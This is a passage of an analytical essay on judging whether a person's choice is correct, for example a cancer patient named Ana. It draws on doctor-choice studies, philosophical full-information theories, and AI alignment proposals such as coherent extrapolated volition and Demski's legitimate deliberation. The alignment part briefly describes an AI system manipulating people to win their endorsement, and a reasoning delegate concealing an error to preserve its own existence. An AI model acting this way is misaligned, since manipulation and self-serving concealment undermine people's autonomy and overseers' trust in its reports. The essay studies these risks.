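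Now suppose that people who dislike sweet drinks are more likely to become nutritionists, and that these nutritionists bought only 8.5 litres before their training. Learning about nutrition reduced their purchases by 1.5 litres, and the other 1.5 litres of the gap was a difference in taste. If knowledge would have the same effect on the household, its error is 1.5 litres, half the original estimate. If the nutritionists had bought 7 litres before they trained, there would be no evidence of error.

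This is why the survey asked people how much they like the drinks. With a perfect measure of liking, the researchers in the example would compare the household with nutritionists who enjoy sweet drinks as much as it does. Those nutritionists buy 8.5 litres, so the estimated error would be 1.5 litres, which is correct. If the survey captured only half of the difference in taste, the comparison group would buy 7.75 litres and the estimated error would be 2.25 litres, still 50% too high.

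The shared-tastes assumption is riskier for sugary drinks than for aspirin. If doctors care more than other people about good medicine, the estimate of household error for aspirin would be too low, but if nutritionists care less about cola, the estimate for drinks would be too high. People may also learn about nutrition because they already care more about their health, and a survey question about the importance of health only roughly corrects for that. Training could even change what people enjoy, as wine courses may do, and then part of the gap between experts and other households would not be an error.

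### Doctors' choices and doctors' recommendations

Experts can recommend something different from what they would choose for themselves. In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves* (2011), Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher gave American primary care doctors one of two imaginary cases. In each, one option offered a better chance of survival but a risk of unpleasant side effects. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to say either what they would choose as the patient or what they would recommend to a patient.

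Among 242 doctors who considered a case of colon cancer, 37.8% chose the option with the higher death rate when deciding for themselves, but only 24.5% recommended it to a patient. The other 698 doctors considered a bird flu infection. According to Sleep Review's *Making a recommendation changes how doctors think about medical choices*, the treatment halved the rate of bad outcomes from the flu but killed 1% of patients and permanently paralysed 4%. Of the doctors who imagined being infected, 62.9% refused the treatment, while 48.5% of those advising a patient recommended against it.

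In the flu case, a panel of these doctors deciding by majority would reject the treatment if asked what they would do themselves, but narrowly favour it if asked what a patient should do. The wording of the question changed how the doctors weighed death against disability. Greater knowledge in one group can't explain the difference, because the researchers assigned the questions at random and everyone had the same facts.

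These doctors were healthy and only imagining an illness, and experts who do this can also disagree with each other. *Oncologists vary in their willingness to undertake anti-cancer therapies* (1991) reports that university oncologists who considered how they would proceed if they had cancer reached no consensus for many forms of the disease. The oncologists worked together and presumably knew much the same things, so the researchers suggest that their personal values differed. Ana could therefore ask several oncologists what they would do in her place and get different answers, all of them well informed.

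### When doctors give birth

Childbirth lets researchers observe real decisions, because many doctors become patients and surgeons often have discretion over whether to operate. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) matched California's birth records for 1996 to 2005 with its register of licensed doctors. They compared 3,286 doctors having their first baby with hundreds of thousands of other first-time mothers from families with at least one college graduate.

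In most hospitals, mothers who were doctors were 2.1 percentage points less likely than other mothers to have a caesarean section, a relative reduction of about 7%. Both groups scheduled the operation in advance about equally often. The whole difference came from caesareans begun after labour had started, when guidelines are often unclear and a patient has no time for a second opinion. In Texas, where the records named the obstetrician, doctors had fewer caesareans than other mothers with the same obstetrician.

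Knowledge is a good explanation for doctors' lower caesarean rates when they give birth. In Texas, mothers who were doctors in specialties relevant to childbirth or surgery had rates about 4 percentage points lower than mothers who weren't doctors, while doctors in other specialties had rates only about 1 point lower. If obstetricians were simply deferring to fellow doctors, specialty should have mattered less.

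Financial incentives seemed to affect the treatment of mothers who were doctors less than that of other mothers. Obstetricians usually earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, but some Californian hospitals belong to a health insurer, which loses money on unnecessary surgery. Other mothers had caesarean rates nearly 5 points lower in those hospitals, while doctors had about the same rate in both kinds. Doctors had more caesareans than other mothers in the insurer's hospitals, so the first result does not show that informed patients want less surgery in general. In both settings, doctors' knowledge seems to have protected them as patients from the hospital's financial interests.

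Johnson and Rehavi could also check the results without assuming that doctors and other mothers have the same tastes. Outside the insurer's hospitals, about 9% of all mothers had serious tears and 4.5% had infections, and both rates were more than a percentage point lower for doctors. Their babies did no worse on any measure. Almost nobody wants a tear or an infection, so these figures are better evidence that the doctors' treatment was good than the fact that doctors received it. The infection figure is weaker evidence than the tear figure, because doctors may also take better care of themselves after they go home.

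The treatment was never the mother's choice alone, because obstetricians also influenced it. *A Doctor Will See You Now* (Johnson, Rehavi and colleagues, 2016) used the near-random assignment of patients to obstetricians at birth and found that obstetricians were 25% more likely to perform a caesarean on a woman who was already their own patient. They also helped these patients avoid the complications of long and difficult births. This makes it less likely that obstetricians gave fellow doctors fewer caesareans because they knew these patients better. But it also suggests that an obstetrician who cares particularly about a patient may see advantages in operating sooner, so a low caesarean rate isn't necessarily a sign of better care.

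### Whether to trust the advice or the personal choice

Patients who ask a doctor "What would you do?" probably assume that the doctor's own choice is the more honest answer, and there is some reason to think so. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* describes an earlier Israeli study in which over two thirds of doctors said they would not want a feeding tube if they had advanced dementia, although many believed the tubes prevent serious complications. One explanation is that doctors feel pressure from the family, their workplace and social norms when they decide for a patient, but not when they decide for themselves.

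Personal choices can also be careless. *The Discrepancy Between Influenza Vaccine Recommendation and Uptake Among Healthcare Workers* found that only 22% of the Chinese health workers it surveyed had a flu vaccination every year. More than half of those who had never had one said they had forgotten. *Medical screening tests and vaccination among hospital-based physicians in Israel* (2022) found that most doctors believed in screening tests for themselves, but at least half had not undergone them, usually for lack of time. A researcher who took these choices as informed would conclude that vaccination and screening are hardly worth the trouble. The health workers' advice is the better guide here, because they would regard their own failure to act as a lapse.

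Some commentators on Ubel's study favoured doctors' recommendations over their personal choices more strongly than Ubel did. MJA InSight+ (2011) suggested that doctors facing their own treatment should ask what they would recommend to a patient. Ubel told American Medical News (2011) that he would sometimes expect recommendations to be better because they are more dispassionate, but not always. In the same article Timothy Quill, a palliative care specialist, advised doctors who notice that their recommendations differ from their own choices to check themselves for bias.

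Doctors don't always choose gentler care for themselves. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* (2014), only 3% of doctors said they would recommend an intensive cancer therapy with a 1% chance of benefit to patients, but 7% would accept it for themselves. Healthy people without medical training showed the opposite pattern, with 10% accepting it for themselves and 21% recommending it. These results don't support a simple rule for correcting a doctor's advice.

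An expert's own choice is most useful when the options differ mainly in facts that ordinary people get wrong, as with two kinds of aspirin, but the expert's advice is a better guide when their behaviour reflects forgetfulness or a busy week. When the options involve a trade-off between survival and quality of life, neither the choice nor the advice has much authority on its own. As Ubel told the Associated Press for *Doctors choose riskier care for themselves* (2011), doctors should find out what patients value most before giving advice, and patients should ask for the reasons behind it.

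Ana could do better than asking "What would you do?" by finding oncologists who have had a cancer like hers and share her priorities. If most of them chose the milder treatment, that would be much better evidence for her than the votes of five healthy doctors. This is like comparing a household with nutritionists who share its taste for sweet drinks. But it requires a description of Ana's priorities, and her hour with the AI system might change them, and with them which oncologists match her best.

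## Ideal judges and the fully informed self

An oncologist who has had cancer may be a better guide for Ana than one who hasn't, but the oncologist still has her own priorities and has lived through only her own treatment. Philosophers have tried to get past these limits by describing a hypothetical judge. Some propose an ideal judge who need not know Ana at all, and others propose a fully informed version of Ana.

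### Good critics and people who know both pleasures

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume looked for a rule that could reconcile people's different sentiments about art, or at least show which to accept. He found it in the joint verdict of good critics. A good critic has sound sense and delicate perception, has practised judging many works and compared them, and is free of prejudice.

To explain delicacy, Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says the same but tastes iron. People laugh at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The key proves that the men had noticed something real, but not that a trace of leather makes wine worse.

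The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked, in response to Hume, why someone who is not an ideal critic should care what ideal critics enjoy. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, sets out Levinson's answer, which starts from masterpieces, works that have stood the test of time. Ideal critics are people whose taste is developed enough to appreciate masterpieces fully, so the works they enjoy most are the ones with the most to offer. Anyone who wants rewarding experiences therefore has a reason to develop her taste in the same direction, much as she might take a wine course, but the critics' preferences don't tell her what she would enjoy with the taste she has now.

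Levinson also saw a drawback to training. A person's preferences in art partly make her who she is, and if all ideal critics prefer the same works, she would lose something distinctive by becoming one. He replied that ideal critics would still have different histories, make different choices among equally good works, and experience the same work in different ways. Riggle objects that Levinson had defined an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, so different histories and experiences are irrelevant. If one critic favors Warhol today and another favors Motherwell, they may only be in different moods.

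Riggle also doubts that the loss counts against the ideal. Someone can have practical reasons to keep an unusual taste without having aesthetic ones, just as it might be useful to believe something false. That defence works for a theory of good taste, but a theory of what is good for Ana has to count the loss if losing her own taste would make her life worse.

John Stuart Mill used judges to rank pleasures instead of works of art. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer it, apart from any feeling of moral obligation. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill added to Hume's account the requirement that judges have experienced both options. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) sees this test as an inspiration for later theories. In his version for a single person, one option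 is better for her than another if she is fully acquainted with both and prefers it for its own sake.

Mill's version was closer to a vote. If most patients who had tried both of Ana's treatments preferred the stronger one, his test would favour it for her too, however unusual her priorities. He also had to explain why some people who know the higher pleasures give them up for lower ones, and he thought they had already lost the capacity for the higher ones. That may be true of some of them, but a defender of the test can use the same explanation to dismiss any judge whose preference they dislike.

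### Competent judges and the ideal observer

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls described moral judges who could actually exist. His competent moral judge has at least average intelligence and knows what an intelligent person can reasonably be expected to know about the world. She looks for reasons on both sides of a question, tries to allow for her own prejudices, and can imagine what matters to people whose lives are unlike hers.

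Rawls also set conditions on the circumstances of each judgment, counting it only if the judge had looked carefully into a real conflict, felt certain, and had nothing to gain or fear from the result. She also had to reach it without deliberately applying a moral principle, because Rawls wanted to find principles that would explain such judgments, and it would be circular if the judges had already used them. To avoid the same circularity, he defined competence by the judge's characteristics and not by her conclusions. Selecting by characteristics is a good rule for any expert panel, since an organiser who picks judges because they agree with her learns nothing from their agreement.

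In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say how any ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once as vividly as if seeing them. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left out moral knowledge because a definition of "right" that relied on an observer who already knew what was right would be circular.

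Nobody can recruit such an observer, and one would be a strange guide to Ana's decision anyway. Disinterest helps in judging whether her doctor treated her fairly. But Ana's choice depends partly on how much she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, and someone without her attachments might give that too little weight. Theories of a person's own good therefore keep much of the observer's knowledge but start from that person's desires.

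### From informed desires to an informed adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts and to logic. He named this process cognitive psychotherapy and excluded from it praise, blame, rewards and pressure from a respected person. Suppose a man dreads all dogs because one bit him when he was four. By Brandt's test, the dread is irrational if it would fade if he repeatedly and vividly considered how rarely dogs bite, but rational, however odd it seems, if it would survive any amount of such reflection.

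Brandt added a psychological process that works on the person's own desires. A psychologist could carry out at least part of it. But the process becomes problematic if we use the desires left at the end to show what is good for the person as they were at the beginning.

What is good for a person can't simply be whatever she would want for herself with full information, because she may need things that her fully informed self would not. For example, Ana may need a second opinion from another oncologist. A fully informed Ana would not want one, because she would already know everything the oncologist could tell her. The definition therefore implies that a second opinion is worthless to the actual Ana, even though she lacks that information and needs it. The same problem arises for anything that helps people cope with their limits, such as writing down questions before an appointment.

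Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids it by changing the question. He calls the actual person A and the informed person A+. His definition has three steps:

1. Give A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, no errors in working out how to reach her ends, and full information about herself and her circumstances. She is now A+.
2. Ask A+ what she would want herself to want or seek if she were in A's actual position, with A's limits. Don't ask what she wants as A+.
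3. Whatever would satisfy the wants she names is good for A.

A+, the fully informed version of Ana, doesn't need a second opinion, but she knows how little the actual Ana understands and would want her to get one. A+ is an adviser, and the actual Ana does not have to resemble her.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, even though he knows that Lonnie would find them unappealing. Another traveller, Tad, has the same illness but happens to want clear fluids, and he recovers. Railton uses the difference to argue that a person's interests can explain something observable, because people whose wants match their interests will usually do better than others.

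Tad may have been lucky, and his case shows that agreeing with the adviser is not a measure of how well someone decided. Suppose the milder treatment would give Ana five years instead of two because of an undetected feature of her tumour. The informed Ana would want her to take it. But if the actual Ana cared only about living longer, it would still be unreasonable for her to choose it based on the figures her doctor gave her. An AI system that talked her into it would help her live longer, but it would not improve her reasoning.

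### Four premises about the fully informed self

The claim that what is good for Ana is what her fully informed self would want for her combines several ideas:

1. There is a fact about what Ana would want for herself if she fully grasped the lives open to her.
2. The person who fully grasped them would still have authority over Ana.
3. Full information would correct Ana's preferences without damaging them.
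4. The corrected preferences make an option good for her, and are not merely evidence that it is good.

Critics who reject only the last premise could still treat a fully informed Ana's judgment as excellent evidence, unlike those who reject the first premise, who think there is no such person to consult.

### Comparing every possible life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, the informed person must know what each would be like to live. A description may leave out what only experience teaches. If she instead lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would change how she experienced the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has already kissed several people can't find out what another kiss would have been like as a first kiss.

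Losing her memory before each life would solve that problem, but her verdicts could then conflict, because she would reach them at different times and with different experiences behind her. Combining them would require a rule, which full information does not supply. If all her memories returned at the end, she might be able to compare the lives, but only as someone who had lived dozens of them, which is unlike being any of the people she remembers. Gwern Branwen reconstructs this argument step by step in *Against utilitarianism*.

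Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a further objection, about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing it, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity. Unlike a choice between peach and liquorice ice cream, this choice changes the person who makes it. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. Someone who could appreciate both would have to change character to suit each one, and might have no settled personality left on which to base a preference.

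Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Gerald Beaulieu (1997), whose thesis Branwen summarises, argues that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate very different points of view. Anton Tupa (2006) doubts that the informed person needs to take up those points of view. He thinks she could assess a life from facts about it, because knowing what something is like is not in itself a way of evaluating it. This is plausible for some facts, such as whether Ana will lose her job if she has a treatment. It is less plausible for nausea, because the feeling seems to be a large part of what she has to evaluate.

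Other defenders accept less precision. Stephen Campbell (2006) suggests comparing lives in pairs, with a points system to deal with ties and circular preferences. But points may not resolve a circle. Suppose an informed Ana prefers a life near her family to one of travel, travel to a demanding job, and the job to life near her family. With one point for each win, all three lives tie. Campbell accepts that a ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as when people compare ice creams. A reader commenting on Branwen's essay goes further, and suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, neither life may be better for her.

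Branwen's solution is to stop requiring the informed judge to be infallible. This is sensible if the judge is estimating what is good for Ana, but if the judge's preferences are what make a life good for Ana, the judge cannot be wrong. Allowing some pairs of lives to have no ranking avoids this difficulty, and it would also fit a person who could reasonably have chosen either life.

Railton had tried to make the informed person's verdict more definite by starting with small changes in belief. People can often predict how one new fact would change what someone wants, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A large change in belief is a series of small ones, so it might be possible to extend such predictions to full information. Railton called it a big "if" whether the order of the changes would matter. The first-kiss example suggests that it does for some experiences, so the fully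 informed Ana could differ depending on the order in which she learned things.

Ana can still compare two cancer treatments without knowing every life she might have led, and a former patient who switched from one treatment to the other has felt the side effects of both. The objection is much stronger against a theory that ranks all possible lives than against a limited comparison between options that leave a person's character mostly unchanged.

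### Authority over the actual person

Rosati also argues that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. Norlin gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. If the actual person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than the wishes of an imaginary self who craves chocolate would move someone who hates it.

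Suppose the informed Ana wants the stronger treatment because she fully grasps her children's fear of losing her. The actual Ana loves her children and knows they are afraid, but does not feel their fear as intensely. She could say that the informed Ana is wiser, or that the informed Ana has become someone who puts her children's peace of mind ahead of her own comfort, and both descriptions would fit the change.

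Sobel thinks people already let better-informed preferences guide them without feeling that those preferences belong to a stranger. Visitors, for example, ask locals with similar tastes where to eat. Someone may tell a child who has never tried butter pecan ice cream that she might like it, and if she would, it suits her even though she doesn't want it yet. Railton adds that people who learned they wouldn't want something if fully informed would usually become more doubtful about wanting it now. These replies work well when a person's existing tastes would produce the new preference, but less well for the adviser with new empathy, because the information has also given that adviser a new capacity.

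Beaulieu gives a different reply in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997). Rosati objects that the theory identifies the actual person with her current motives, although her ideals about what sort of person to be may conflict with them. Beaulieu answers that these ideals belong among her motives. The tactless friend may wish she were kinder, in which case her empathetic adviser's recommendations reflect something she already wants. But someone content to be tactless has no such ideal, so Beaulieu's reply gives her no reason to listen to the adviser.

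Rosati would still give authority to some better-informed desires, namely those a person would have under conditions that she herself, when sober and aware, finds authoritative. Norlin explains that these are ordinary good conditions, in which someone is free of emotional distress and knows the available information but not everything. Ana could accept a calm week with the medical facts as a fair test of what she wants, yet refuse to be bound by an Ana with greatly expanded powers. Relying on conditions she accepts gives the verdict more authority but makes it less independent, since an AI system that has influenced her might also have influenced which conditions she accepts.

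### Whether full information could do harm

Facts can also affect people in ways that do not look like learning. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard imagined that if he fully and vividly realised what people's insides are like, he might be too disgusted to enjoy eating with them. His disgust would not rest on a mistake about anatomy, but it would hardly show that dinner with friends is bad for him.

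In 1994, Sobel raised the more drastic possibility that a person with perfect information might find her actual self so limited that she wished that self dead, or might go mad from the difficulty of comparing lives. Branwen dismisses this as treating an ideal mind too much like a human one. A sufficiently powerful mind could presumably hold disturbing facts without going mad. But the less the informed Ana reacts like a human, the harder it is to explain why her wishes should have authority over the human Ana.

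Firth's requirement of calm can work against vividness, so it may not solve the problem. If Ana pictures the eighth week of nausea exactly as it would feel, she may be frightened. Staying perfectly calm may mean that she hasn't grasped it. An evaluator could let the calm Ana remember the fear instead of feeling it, but would have to decide how closely the memory should resemble the fear.

Railton saw a version of this difficulty and called it a measurement problem. Giving people enough information to reveal their interests may disturb their psychology and so change what is being observed. The informed person may also be unable to set aside her own wishes when she advises her actual self. Railton did not think this was a reason to give up, since even asking people about their present preferences tends to change the answers. He thought anyone who attributes interests to people needs a theory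 of the disturbance, much as an engineer corrects for the heat that a thermometer absorbs.

Another way to avoid the harm is to require less information. According to Sobel, the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that a person have no relevant false beliefs, and David Lewis required only accurate imagination. Ana would need to know what the treatments do and what living with them is like, but not the detailed anatomy. This removes Gibbard's case, because anatomy has little to do with what dinner is like, but not cases in which the distressing fact is part of the option itself. If picturing the nausea makes Ana want to stop treatment, someone has to judge whether she has understood it or panicked, and the facts about nausea aren't enough to decide that.

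### Why improve attitudes that make things good?

Someone who wants to know the time has reason to replace a weak battery in her watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a new battery makes the watch more likely to show it correctly. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch pointed out that she would have no such reason if the watch's reading determined the time, since even a slow watch would then be right. He raised the same problem for theories on which a person's desires make a treatment good for her. If her desires make it good, it is unclear why anyone should correct them before relying on them.

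A defender could answer that uncorrected desires give absurd results, such as that milk is good for Lonnie. Enoch replies that this only patches the theory to fit conclusions its defenders already accept, and that many other theories could fit them too. A defender could also answer that people trust their desires more when they know what they are choosing. Enoch thinks they do so because they believe there is an independent truth to get right. He makes an exception for defenders who admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose the theory as a replacement for it. As Sobel notes, Brandt and Railton were among those who offered their theories in that spirit, so this is a large exception.

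Sobel's own answer is that information shows a person what she is choosing. He compares it to a careful ice cream tasting. The organisers have the taster clean her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They don't need to know which flavour she ought to prefer. The procedure aims at the fact of what each flavour tastes like to her, and her liking then determines which is best for her.

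Similarly, if Ana wants the stronger treatment because she thinks "heavy fatigue" means needing an afternoon nap, she wants something the treatment does not offer. Correcting her belief does not impose a value on her. Sobel finds the same aim in the 19th-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who asked what a person would desire if they had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of the result.

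Sobel's defence answers Enoch on facts and imagination, but it does not justify every improvement that philosophers have added. Making Ana impartial or more sympathetic would change her without improving her forecast of the fatigue, so it would need another defence. Sobel also accepts that his rationale loses its force wherever a perfect forecast is impossible, and he had argued earlier that nobody could have one for all the lives open to her. His defence is therefore much more secure for a choice between two treatments than for a theory of a person's whole good.

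Railton resists the watch example differently. On his view, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and the informed Lonnie's wishes follow from those facts. Railton compares this to a physicist with complete knowledge who judges that a radioactive sample has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The laws of physics, not her judgment, make the chance one in five. If Lonnie's adviser is like the physicist, there is an ordinary reason to keep him well informed. But physicists have an independent account of what fixes the chance, whereas Railton's theory defines the relevant facts as the ones the informed Lonnie would use in deciding what to want. Enoch could therefore ask again why the informed Lonnie gets to choose.

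Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Xuanpu Zhuang argued against Railton's version in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025). Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how many different purposes idealization can serve. He thinks a theory that bases a person's good on her attitudes does need to idealize those attitudes, but not in the way most of its supporters suppose.

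### What a measuring instrument would need

Two evaluators could accept Railton's definition and still give opposite answers about Ana. One might imagine her after vividly experiencing the nausea, and the other after vividly experiencing her granddaughter's first day at school. To use the definition as a reference standard, they would have to agree in advance which options to compare, which facts and experiences to include, and how long to wait between the experience and the verdict. They would also need to justify each choice without mentioning the treatment they expect to win.

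The evaluators would then need a way to use evidence about real people to predict what a fully informed Ana, who doesn't exist, would want. Railton suggested looking for a general theory of how desires change with beliefs. With such a theory and enough facts about Ana, the evaluators could predict her informed preferences without imagining the informed Ana. They could test small parts of the theory. For example, they could predict how a patient's choice will change when she learns what surgery does for angina, then tell her and see whether they were right. Success would support predictions about the effects of similar facts, but it would be much weaker evidence of how complete knowledge would change her.

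The same tests could measure the disturbance that worried Railton. Researchers could randomly vary the order in which similar patients receive the same facts, then ask them again which treatment they would choose after the first shock has passed. If the order made a lasting difference, the instrument should report the range of results rather than just an average. The same check would apply to deliberation over months. For some patients the range would include both treatments, so the evaluators would have no grounds for marking either choice as a mistake.

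Even a very consistent instrument could be measuring the wrong thing. In Hume's story, somebody could check the tasters' judgments by emptying the barrel and looking for the key. The evaluators can only ask whether patients who follow the predicted preference are more satisfied, as Railton's comparison of Lonnie and Tad would lead them to expect. But that satisfaction would need checking too, as Susan's regret did, and someone who thinks an extra year matters more than satisfaction would not accept it as the test.

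## A person's own extended deliberation as the standard

Railton defined his informed adviser by what she knows, regardless of how she learned it. Extended deliberation, by contrast, takes months of learning and arguing that the actual Ana would go through herself, and she could begin tomorrow. She could also review the plan beforehand and decide whether she would accept its result. This partly answers Rosati's objection that an imaginary self's wishes may have no authority over the actual person.

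Philosophers often describe the end point of this deliberation as reflective equilibrium, a term Rawls introduced. A person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and revises whichever she trusts less, until the two fit together and she sees no reason to change either. Suppose Ana believes that a longer life is always better, but also that her father was right to stop treatment near the end. She can qualify the principle or change her mind about her father. Either change would make her views consistent, so she can use the definition to decide when to stop, but not which belief to revise.

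### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan for using deliberation in this way comes from work on artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) was looking for a goal to give an AI system far more powerful than its builders. Any list of moral principles the programmers wrote could contain a mistake that people might have to live with forever. He proposed that the system instead work out what people would want if they had learned more and thought for longer.

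His example for a single person is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition" is for box B, which he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Ana's case would be just as simple if she had mixed up the survival figures for the two treatments.

Fred's volition also includes what he would want if he thought faster and were more like the person he wishes to be. Suppose he plans to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, because Fred himself wishes to be free of hatred.

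He used three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Ana's volition has a wide spread if she might end up wanting either treatment, depending on small accidents.
- Muddle is how far the result contradicts itself. Ana's volition is muddled if she would regret whichever treatment she took.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the reason. At a long distance, the result would make no sense to her.

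The collective form extrapolates from everyone alive to what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky included the last condition because people form their views in company, and he did not want to predict what someone would decide in isolation. The system acts where the extrapolated wishes agree, and leaves options open where people's future decisions are unpredictable. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. The system also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. By the time he published the essay, Yudkowsky had come to see these rules about weight and influence as optional.

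He considered giving each person their own extrapolated wish instead, but the programmers would have to set permanent rules, on the first attempt, for how people's wishes interact. A collective verdict could still hand decisions back to individuals later. He also thought a purely individual method might fail for infants. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult human, so extrapolating that mind alone might produce something its parents would find horrifying.

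In a later and simpler summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI system knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. The system would act on those wants to the extent that most existing people would share them.

Both forms leave open how to get from the actual Fred to the improved one. Yudkowsky called this step "something complicated" and joked that the same name could cover replacing Fred with a potted plant and interpreting the waving of its leaves. Programmers would have to choose a starting procedure, which people's extrapolated wishes could then revise. He accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion, and did not mind as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That attitude is reasonable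 for planning a future, since many futures may be good enough, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to say whether Ana chose correctly.

### A goal defined by what someone would conclude

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for defining what is valuable by specifying a way to find out, instead of listing it. In Christiano's version, a hypothetical person has an extremely powerful computer and a vast amount of time, and the AI system tries to raise the score she would finally give the outcome. The system doesn't have to run this process because it can reason about the likely result, much as people can often roughly predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

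*Indirect decision theory* compactly defines the value of a possible world w as U(w), how good "I" would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. For Ana, w might be a life with the milder treatment, and U(w) the rating she would give that life after this process. The definition specifies whose judgment counts and when she makes it, but the difficulty is in specifying how she reflects, which it doesn't do.

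A person who thinks alone for thousands of years could get stuck or lose her sanity, and she would need enough sense at the start to notice if this happened. Letting her continue until her views stop changing may not be safer, because people's views also stop changing when they become dogmatic. Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

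In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) sketch a later version that stays closer to ordinary life. A person picks someone she would trust to decide for her, such as herself after another day of careful thought in safe conditions. That delegate picks the next one, and so on. Ana can judge whether a weekend with her daughter and the medical leaflets would leave her better placed to decide, even though she can't judge what she ought to want after centuries of reflection. The chain can still fail if a late delegate discovers that the reasoning went wrong near the beginning. She might not report the error, because she would not exist in a corrected chain.

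### Legitimate deliberation

Ana may also trust a delegate who doesn't deserve it. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes trusting someone from that person deserving trust. In his terms, one person endorses another's opinion on a question if she expects to adopt it once she learns what it is. Suppose Ana's sister, a nurse, puts the chance that Ana will cope with the stronger treatment at 70%. If Ana would also say 70% after hearing this, she endorses her sister's opinion on that question.

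A principle named after the philosopher Bas van Fraassen requires people to endorse all their future opinions. Demski considers this unrealistic for humans, who forget things and sometimes think while drunk or exhausted. For example, Ana will probably remember yesterday's lunch less well in a year than she does today.

Demski uses "legitimacy" to mean the qualities that make reasoning good, which is what endorsement should aim at. He lists dozens of possible signs of it, such as credible assumptions, or a reasoner who was trying to find the truth and had no favoured conclusion. An AI system designed to maximize endorsement would probably exploit flaws in people's sense of whom to trust. If it also treated all future approval as legitimate, it could manipulate people and take their approval as proof that it had been right. Demski wants the system to disregard conclusions that people reached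 through manipulation, however firmly they now hold them.

An evaluator using this standard could read Ana's conversation with the AI system and check whether the questions left room for either answer, and whether she heard the best case for the treatment she rejected. They would not need to predict where years of thought would lead her. But a conversation could pass this check and end with either treatment. One item on Demski's list could narrow the possible outcomes, because it counts against a line of reasoning if an equally legitimate one leads to the opposite conclusion. For a finely balanced choice like Ana's, though, that might disqualify the arguments on both sides.

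Demski expects legitimacy to be as complicated as human values, and expects people and AI systems to improve their understanding of it together. A reader commenting on the essay objects that people's ideas of legitimacy also conflict, and that following different ideas could lead to different end points, each rejected by supporters of the others. Ana's son may think that a decision this serious is legitimate only if the family makes it together, while Ana thinks she should make it alone.

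### Two reading orders

Ana's deliberation is path dependent if two acceptable ways of deliberating would lead her to choose different treatments. In that case, the standard of "what Ana would choose after extended deliberation" does not pick out one treatment.

Suppose P contains two reading orders for the same two books. One is a memoir by a man who took a gruelling treatment and lived to see his granddaughter start school, and the other is by a hospice nurse who has watched patients spend their last good months too ill to enjoy them. Ana's priorities lie on a scale from 0 (only comfort matters) to 100 (only length of life matters). She starts at 50 and will take the stronger treatment if she ends above 50. The memoir supports a position of 90 and the nurse's book a position of 10. The book she reads first moves her halfway towards its position. She reads the second in light of the first,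 so it moves her only a quarter of the way.

| Order | Start | After the first book | After the second book | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoir, then nurse | 50 | 70 | 55 | Stronger treatment |
| Nurse, then memoir | 50 | 30 | 45 | Milder treatment |

Ana has read the same pages in both cases and made no mistake about them. More time may not bring the two results together. If she keeps rereading the books in turn, and each reading affects her half as much as the one before, she settles at about 57 if she began with the memoir and about 43 if she began with the nurse. If she could give both books equal weight regardless of order, she would end at 50, with no verdict. These numbers are invented, and only experiments on real deliberation can show how large such effects usually are.

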